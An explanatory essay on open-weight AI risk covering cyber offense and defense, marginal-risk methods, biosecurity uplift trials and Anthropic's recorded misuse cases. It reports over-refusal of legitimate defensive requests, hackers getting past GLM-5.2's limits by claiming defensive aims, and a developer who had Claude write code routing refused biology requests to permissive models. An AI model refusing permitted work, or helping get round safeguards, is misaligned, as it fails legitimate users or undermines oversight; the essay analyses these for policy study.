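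A lone offender could rent the machines needed to run a large open-weight model, or pay a company that already hosts one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. These were the developers' own prices for hosted use, so the provider could monitor a customer who paid them. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that a host in a permissive country could offer a model stripped of its safeguards to anyone with an account, and calls the size of a model "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". That seems right about organised groups, but the barrier can still keep out a lone offender until somebody sets up such a service.

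Open availability helps some attackers far more than others. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) recommends that developers specify before testing which attackers they are testing for, including their skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. If tests show that an open-weight model gives little help to a novice with a laptop, developers can infer almost nothing about how much it would help a funded group with a year to work on an attack.

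### The benefits that the same people grant

None of these researchers thinks openness is a mistake in general. AISI says open weights allow private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and safety research that needs access to the weights, including some of AISI's own research. It also values having a model that the provider can't change or withdraw. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can adapt open-weight models to languages that large companies neglect, and that without such models, communities with little money could miss out on AI. Seger and colleagues list outside scrutiny, faster progress and less concentrated control over the technology as benefits.

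Several of these benefits come from the same properties as the risks. The hospital can keep patients' notes private because nobody monitors its copy, and it can rely on the assistant next year because nobody can recall it. It can adapt the model to medical letters because users can change the weights. Once the hospital and the stranger can both download the same file, a developer can't take these freedoms from the stranger and leave them with the hospital.

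People who hold this view therefore want a higher standard for releasing the most capable models, rather than an end to open release. *Beyond the Binary* recommends opening a model only with credible evidence that people can manage its risks. Tse and colleagues would set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and would have developers suspend a release that crosses it. Seger and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors special access, which would preserve much of the outside scrutiny. This approach would do less for the hospital, which would again depend on someone else's computers or permission.

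## The case that wide access makes defenders safer

A hospital that needs permission to use a capable model may lose a way of protecting itself. Some security specialists consider this the greater danger. They argue that when developers or governments hold a model back, attackers find a substitute and defenders go without. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) made this argument in July in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*.

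An attacker can use an AI model to look for flaws that give a way into a program, and the program's makers can use the same model to find and fix those flaws before release. Saxe argues that the outcome therefore depends on who adopts these models, how fast, and how they use them. Saxe expects defenders to do well because they far outnumber attackers and have many more of the processors that run AI. Defenders also control the software and networks under attack, and can test them before attackers do.

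Defenders may also have more to gain. According to Saxe, a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, as anyone who has hired experts to stage a mock attack can confirm. AI therefore adds little for such a team, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt it quickly. Saxe adds that models that can write deceptive messages have been around for a few years, and attackers still haven't transformed their operations.

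Attackers can also download open-weight models that are a few months behind the best hosted ones, remove their refusals and train the models further for hacking. They are unlikely to rely much on a hosted service whose staff look for abuse and block it, so limits on hosted models mostly restrict defenders. Saxe would keep the monitoring but make the strongest cybersecurity abilities widely available in hosted models. He would also have American companies release stronger open-weight models.

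The claim about the gap between open-weight and hosted models has good support. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026, four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, a hosted model. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that the two had similar cyber abilities. The claim that attackers avoid monitored services fits careful professionals better than casual offenders.

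Saxe's point about skilled teams can also support the opposite conclusion. If such a team can break into anything, most organisations are safe mainly because there are too few skilled teams to attack them all. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this shortage of labour is what limits attacks today. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $1,000 on average, so the attack isn't worth making. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attack becomes profitable, and so do attacks on thousands of similar firms, even if the best teams have become no better.

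### When safeguards block a defender

Two weeks after Saxe's post, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because it was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The credentials mentioned in the log never left the company.

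*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, and the company's disclosure was more moderate. In it, Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

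*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such refusals happen. It used 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, with rates ranging from 6.6% for an open-weight Llama model to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For requests to analyse malicious software, the refusal rate was 34.3%. These figures include vague or watered-down answers, and newer models may behave differently.

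The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorisation, and 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. There is some reason to distrust these statements, because an attacker can make them just as easily. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that some hackers got past GLM-5.2's limits by telling it that they wanted to protect their company. A provider that has checked who its users are doesn't have to judge them by the wording of their requests.

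### Small teams and concentrated power

Z.ai made a broader case for access in August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic was then offering Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. As Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, Z.ai argued that a few closed providers shouldn't control advanced defensive tools, and that small security teams and open-source developers should have them too. An open world "must also have an open shield," the company wrote in a post that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to a model for defensive work.

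The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* points out that open-source software underpins most of the world's critical infrastructure, and that only organisations with large budgets have been able to afford the best security tools. But the foundation was supporting Anthropic's programme of vetted access, and open-source maintainers' need for better tools doesn't by itself show that model weights have to be public.

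Z.ai's staged release was a compromise. The company planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model once the weights were public. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on one test), but well behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on another). That mix suits defenders somewhat better than attackers. However, the *GLM-5.3* model card reports that the previous model scored only 24.4% on the second test, so the ability to attack was growing quickly.

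The general arguments for open weights are especially strong for security work. A security team may be unable to send secret code or stolen passwords to another company, and a small team may be unable to pay for a leading hosted model. Independent researchers can study an open-weight model's weaknesses without the developer's consent.

Open weights also limit the power of whoever controls the best tools. If only one company has the best security model, that company decides who may use it for defence, and the company or its government can later change that decision. Forlini reports that in June 2026 US officials invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing of a jailbreak. An organisation that had built its defences around either model would have had no say in the decision. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this concern to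 whole countries, which may face stronger attackers without being able to use AI defences.

A company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and many people build on the models they download. *Beyond the Binary* cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. But few companies can afford to train a leading model, so everyone else still depends on what those companies decide to publish. Saxe worries that if American companies abandon open weights, much of the AI used in democracies could come from models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, and could have permission to run commands on important servers. Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers but considers this a much smaller risk,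 without estimating the size of either.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Saxe's case is about computer security, where defenders have an unusually good remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that programmers can often correct flawed code with a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to users at little cost.

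Even so, giving both sides a better tool doesn't always help the defender. Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra effort by both sides tends to favour attackers when overall effort is low and defenders when it is high. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share *p* of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker is left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws on average. That is 9 if each side finds 10% of the flaws, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90%, and about 1 at 99%.

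The defender does even better if both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws, and a developer can run the model before releasing the program. That is the best argument for Saxe's view. But one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker, and new code introduces new flaws. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out, however, that an attack usually takes several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice it.

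The calculation also holds only if somebody fixes the flaws the defender finds. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that its Mythos Preview model flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source code as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real, though not all of those were serious. AI can also help with repairs. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the finalists' AI systems together found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%.

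Each organisation then has to install the patch, but Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In the example above, if each side finds 90% of the flaws but a firm never installs the patches, the attacker has 90 usable flaws instead of 9. Small firms are not clearly catching up either. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year, although the very smallest firms improved on some measures.

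Hospitals and power companies have a further reason to adopt defensive tools slowly, because a faulty one could interrupt their work, while an attacker whose attempt fails can try again. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. When the defenders had to keep their services running, the two sides' success rates did not differ significantly. This is evidence against a large built-in advantage for attackers, but the defenders in these contests were present and ready to act.

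### Harms that nobody can patch

Outside software, greater numbers and early access help defenders less. Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields by asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether a defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. The table covers similar questions for five kinds of harm.

| Field | Who can use AI faster | Main defence | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
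| Software in development | The developer, who can test it before release | Correcting the code for every user at once | The developer |
| Old systems in small organisations | Usually the attacker | Installing updates and replacing equipment | The organisation and the people it serves |
| Fraud by imitation | The swindler, who needs only one convincing message or call | Confirming requests by another route and stopping suspicious payments | Banks, employers and the people they deal with |
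| Sexual images made without consent | The abuser, who can act before the victim knows | Removing copies afterwards | Largely the person pictured |
| Pathogens | Uncertain, but an attacker need not wait for a vaccine | Screening orders, detecting outbreaks, and treatment or vaccination | Governments and the whole population |

Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The "flaw" was that people recognise each other by voice, which is too useful a habit to give up. Software might detect the imitation, but someone would have to monitor calls, and the software would sometimes flag real ones.

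A woman whose colleague makes a sexual image of her gains nothing from having the same image generator. A platform can use AI to find and remove copies, but people may already have seen them. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen might also help vaccine researchers, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. Developers can test a program and fix its weaknesses before release, but nobody can fix a whole population's vulnerability to a virus that way.

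These differences matter because a general-purpose model can serve several fields, so weights published for software maintainers also reach scammers. Seger and colleagues note that openness often favours defence in ordinary software, but they tentatively expect the balance to shift further towards attackers with capable AI models.

### Who counts as a defender

Developers could instead give a model to defenders first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access. Low-risk abilities would go to everyone, riskier ones to selected defenders under supervision, and the most dangerous to very few. Developers would choose defenders by how securely they can use the model and how much others depend on them. A software supplier would rank highly for dependence, since a hospital can benefit from the supplier's patch without using the model itself.

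Anthropic similarly gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The first group included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, according to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026).

But a supplier's patch won't correct a setting that the hospital chose badly. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking a publicly available model to check his simple personal website. The model found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and spent about an hour fixing them, partly by changing settings that he wouldn't have known how to configure. Many of the weaknesses were probably harmless on their own, but the example still supports Saxe's call for wide hosted access, because no vetting programme would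 have given Brockman's website high priority.

Restricting access also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. A skilled independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for her, and a foreign hospital may depend on another government's approval. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that tight restrictions could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and leave those outside the programme unprepared if attackers obtain similar tools. It singles out water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities as attractive targets that often lack even basic security services.

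Publishing the weights would spare developers this choice, but a school without security staff could do little with them. One of the report's proposals would help such a school more directly. A trusted operator, perhaps a government, would keep the model and use it to test other organisations' defences. The operator would have to check that each client owned the systems it wanted tested, which is easier than judging whether to trust the client with the model. The school would still need someone to fix whatever the test found.

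## How much AI adds to what a malicious person could already do

The marginal risk of a model is the chance that someone causes a particular harm with it, minus the chance that they would cause it without it, using search engines, books, other models and hired help. If a stranger's fake bank email would fool one recipient in 1,000 without the model and three in 1,000 with it, the model adds two victims for every 1,000 emails.

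A model can also change how many people try. Suppose 100 swindlers send 1,000 emails each, and one email in 1,000 finds a victim, for a total of 100 victims. If an easy-to-use AI tool triples that success rate and attracts another 100 swindlers who send as many emails, the total rises to 600. Experiments usually measure the change in the success rate but not the change in the number of people who try.

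### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing an open model. The first is to describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. In the stranger's case, the threat is one person with a home computer sending emails that appear to come from a bank. The second step is to find out how much of this fraud already happens without open models, and the third is to list the existing defences, such as spam filters and the bank's checks on unusual transfers.

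The fourth step is to look for evidence of what open models add. If the filters catch the new emails as easily as the old ones, the models may add very little. The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using models themselves. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly the cost of running a model will fall.

The first step separates threats that are often confused. Kapoor and colleagues complained that researchers often discuss "cybersecurity risk" as one thing, when finding flaws in software and writing malicious programs need separate assessments. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still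 didn't compare models systematically with a baseline.

The assessor also has to choose the baseline. Comparing a model with internet search shows whether it leaves people worse off than before such models existed. The assessor can instead compare it with the same model behind an API to see what publishing the weights would add, but then has to test how well the API's safeguards work rather than assume they do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so a decision to release a model can't rest on it alone.

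### From possible misuse to likely misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three questions for judging whether people are likely to misuse a model in a particular way. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility means that the model can do the task, even once. Red teams usually test this before release. A failed test doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest that developers leave a safety margin by assuming that a model can do something dangerous if it comes close.

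Performance covers how well, reliably and cheaply the model does the task compared with the alternatives. An attacker has little reason to use a model that is expensive, unreliable or no better than existing tools. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so a propagandist could probably use a model to fake letters from voters. Testers should also try versions without safeguards, since attackers may have those.

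Observed use shows what people do with the model, which experts often predict badly. In the 1980s, American officials feared that if encryption code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into US networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals, who used encryption to hide what they were doing. Evidence from observed use has gaps too, because people hide their crimes.

Public discussion of biological weapons has sometimes taken evidence that AI could plausibly help an attacker as proof that it adds to what the attacker could already do. In 2023, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the exercise attracted attention from policymakers. It was good evidence of plausibility, but it did not measure marginal risk because nobody had checked how the same students would have done with Google.

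### Testing novices in a laboratory

Two early studies made that comparison. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. The models dated from summer 2023. Kapoor and colleagues cite this study and one by OpenAI as finding that models did not significantly increase access to the necessary information. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

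A written plan is a poor test of that last point, because a person may know what to do and still fail to do it in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether a model helps with the physical work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in summer 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and about half from biological fields, and randomly chose which of them could use AI models.

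The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use ordinary websites, including YouTube. The 77 people in the model group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested the models' usefulness more than their safeguards. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

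Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it.

The result surprised many specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to predict what the trial would find. According to Hong and colleagues, they forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with models and 12% without. The forecasters overestimated both how much the models would help and, by a wide margin, how many novices would succeed without AI. METR (2026), which evaluates AI and had a researcher on the trial team, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

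### Why a null result can mislead

This trial was too small to show whether the models helped. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and a difference between four and five is very weak evidence about the true effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to more than doubling it.

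A doubling could matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon. Suppose a model really raised the success rate from 5% to 10%. A trial would need enough people to have a good chance of detecting that, conventionally 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

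The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much results vary by chance in the two groups. The divisor is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect, so smaller differences need far larger trials. About 430 people per group would mean more than 860 novices in a laboratory for weeks.

Active Site had fewer than a fifth of that number. It had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The work turned out to be much harder. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

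The less demanding measures hint at some benefit. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it does make a very large benefit unlikely. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little but did not make them competent virologists.

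The participants had a working laboratory and the materials they needed, and they did the steps as separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. But a real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, and might learn to use the models better than the participants did. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

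### Why a test score can overstate real ability

Novices gain much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biological expertise difficult questions and design problems from eight test sets. Ten alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, usually did one task in one of those two ways. The models dated from 2025.

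Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, novices without them 10.4%, and experts without AI 31.0%. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

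One exception is instructive. On a long virology problem, the group with models scored slightly worse than the group without, 53.4% against 58.2%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. They suspect that much of the models' usual advantage lay in finding the right source, which would make the measured uplift depend on how well informed the comparison group is. (An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable.)

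Over roughly the same period, models helped novices a great deal in answering test questions but little, if at all, in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues offer several explanations. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or when an answer is wrong. In the trial, models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

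Goldstein and Sastry point out that a test score can be misleading for other reasons. The answers may have been in the training data, or a model may rely on a quirk of the test, such as the longest option often being correct. A developer can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it much more useful.

Low scores used to be reassuring, because a model that cannot answer questions about a laboratory technique is unlikely to be able to teach it. METR argues that this reassurance is gone because models now beat experts on most such tests. High scores are still a warning, but, as METR also points out, they don't show how much a person could do with the model.

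### The developers' own trials

AI companies also run trials, usually to decide which safeguards a model needs. In 2025 Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold gain among people using Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire biological weapons, according to Gupta and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues say that such results contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards, but that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, such as eight to ten people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Adding safeguards on that basis is more cautious than waiting for a statistically significant result, and it is a better rule when trials are small and the possible harm is very large.

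In Amazon's far larger trial, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people use either a model that Amazon had not yet released or internet search alone to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some people wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones people had used the model for.

The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if at least one measure of a plan's quality improved by a tenth of its scale or more, the improvement was statistically significant, and it appeared in both new and revised plans. Of the biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological plans, only the radiological ones met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the threshold.

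The strict rule makes a positive finding more convincing but a negative one less so, because a model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would not count. The biology comparison included only 49 people who had the model from the start and 90 who did not. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the experts' grades are predictions.

### A baseline that moves

Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Part of the evidence is a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, so the trial had no comparison group working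 without a model.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical significance, yet it concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zeros make this plausible for most novices, but the trial couldn't measure uplift over search engines and books, because it had no group that used only those. It is impossible to tell whether the best Kimi user would have done well without the model. Beam refuses dangerous biology requests more often than most open models do, which may explain part of the gap between the groups, but an attacker could remove the refusals.

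The choice of Kimi K3 as the baseline matters even more than the size of the trial. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of completing a harmful project with books and a search engine. The first capable open-weight model raises the chance to 4%, and each of the next four releases adds half a percentage point. Each of the four later developers can truthfully report that its model added little to what was already available, even though the five releases together raised the chance from 1% to 6%.

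Each developer's argument is sound for its own decision. For example, Kimi K3 would still have been available if Reflection had held Beam back. But a regulator who approved every release on this basis would accept the combined increase from all of them without ever considering it. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding other foundation models from its baseline of publicly available information. Amazon did much the same by comparing its model with internet search.

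Developers could report how much a new model adds to both the tools people had before capable models existed and the best open-weight model at the time of release. The first difference shows how far the total risk has risen, and the second shows how much this release would change it. If the first is large and the second is small, withholding the new model will achieve little, and the remaining options are mostly defences outside the model.

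A newcomer can also add risk without being more capable. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so it needs much less memory and more people could run it. (Smaller open-weight models existed already, so the effect may be slight.)

### Novices, trained biologists and state programmes

Most of these trials tested novices, partly because they are easy to recruit. Governments and companies also worry about novices because there are so many. The evidence suggests that a novice using a mid-2025 model was still very unlikely to manage the laboratory work, even if the model could answer exam questions better than a virologist.

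People with some training could plausibly gain more, but the trials so far offer little support for this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that basic university training in biology helps people ask a model precise questions and judge its answers. In the Active Site trial, prior experience made no significant difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, though all the participants had little experience. Amazon's biology volunteers had all taken at least one relevant college course, and the model gave them no material uplift.

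A small improvement for trained people could matter more than a large one for novices. In a hypothetical example, a model that doubles the chances of 1,000 novices from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one success on average, while one that raises the chances of 50 trained people from 20% to 24% adds two. Very few trained biologists want to hurt anyone, but a trial of novices wouldn't detect how much a model helps those who do.

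Trials of experts would be much harder to run because, as METR explains, it is difficult to recruit teams of experts, define success when the research is new, and supervise dangerous work responsibly. Meanwhile, the companies have to rely on judgement. In the paper on profiling attackers, Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. This means that the available tests could no longer show that the model wouldn't help them, not that there is evidence it would.

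### How quickly the results age

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well behind the best models.

Open-weight models have since passed the hosted models of 2025 on some tests. When Zhang and colleagues ran hosted models from 2025 on the test about dangerous pathogens, the models averaged 41.1% without human help. In Reflection's tests in late 2026, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61%. Reflection used a newer set of questions, so the comparison is only approximate. These scores don't show that novices would now succeed in a laboratory. Most of Reflection's volunteers got zero for their plans, even though they had models that scored about 60% on the test.

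The practical barrier may weaken even if models' answers don't improve, because people are getting more used to working with models and some systems can now do part of the manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes one such system, BioMARS, in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as a person does. Few people have access to such a robot, but it weakens the argument that a lack of laboratory skill will always stop novices.

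METR wants researchers to run large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and to use quicker tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though METR expects later ones to be faster. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its provider thought, the provider can tighten the safeguards, so a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. METR notes that this reasoning fails when a developer can't reverse a release. A company about to publish a model's weights has to rely on trials of older models and estimate for itself how much improvements since then have changed the risk.

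## What recorded misuse shows and what it cannot show

Trials estimate what people could do with a model, but providers of hosted models can see some of what people actually do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is an unusually detailed record of misuse, covering operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The people involved included suspected state spies, criminals, spyware vendors, propagandists and political activists. They used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities.

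### Hackers on a monitored service

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including some that listed people's political opinions, and built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name. The operation ran for a month on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense.

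A second group, whose methods resembled those of Russian state spies, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested the group's malicious software against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

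According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as they did before AI, but needed far less labour. That fits Murphy and Stone's argument that a shortage of skilled labour holds attacks back. However, these cases have no comparison group, so nobody knows how far the activist would have got without Claude.

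The cases count against Saxe's expectation that attackers would mostly avoid a service whose staff look for abuse. These attackers could have downloaded an open-weight model, but they stole keys, bought access from resellers and disguised their locations to use Claude, presumably because it was better or easier to use. Attackers who stayed away would not appear in Anthropic's records, so we can't tell from these cases how common either choice is.

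Anthropic says it "disrupted" all these operations, but the results varied widely. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the group had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

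In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so banning the consultant stopped Claude's help with the design but did not affect the system already in use.

### Research that could have supported biological weapons

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could have helped someone make a weapon. The safeguards had very different effects in each.

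| Research | Effect of the safeguards | What Claude did for the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Edited later research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to weaker models | Helped with data analysis, study design and writing |
| Genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
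| Cataloguing and optimising animal venoms | Largely let it through | Helped build the catalogue and the design software |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Largely let it through | Helped with the research and the progress reports |

The first case shows that a successful block may achieve little. In May 2026, a classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed to find mutations that made the virus more harmful. Such research can contribute to vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

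Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Anthropic inferred from the later documents that it had gone beyond a proposal.

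In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Stronger safeguards on the better models limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help. The classifier allowed the venom and toxin work by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, not to evaluate specialists' work on new compounds.

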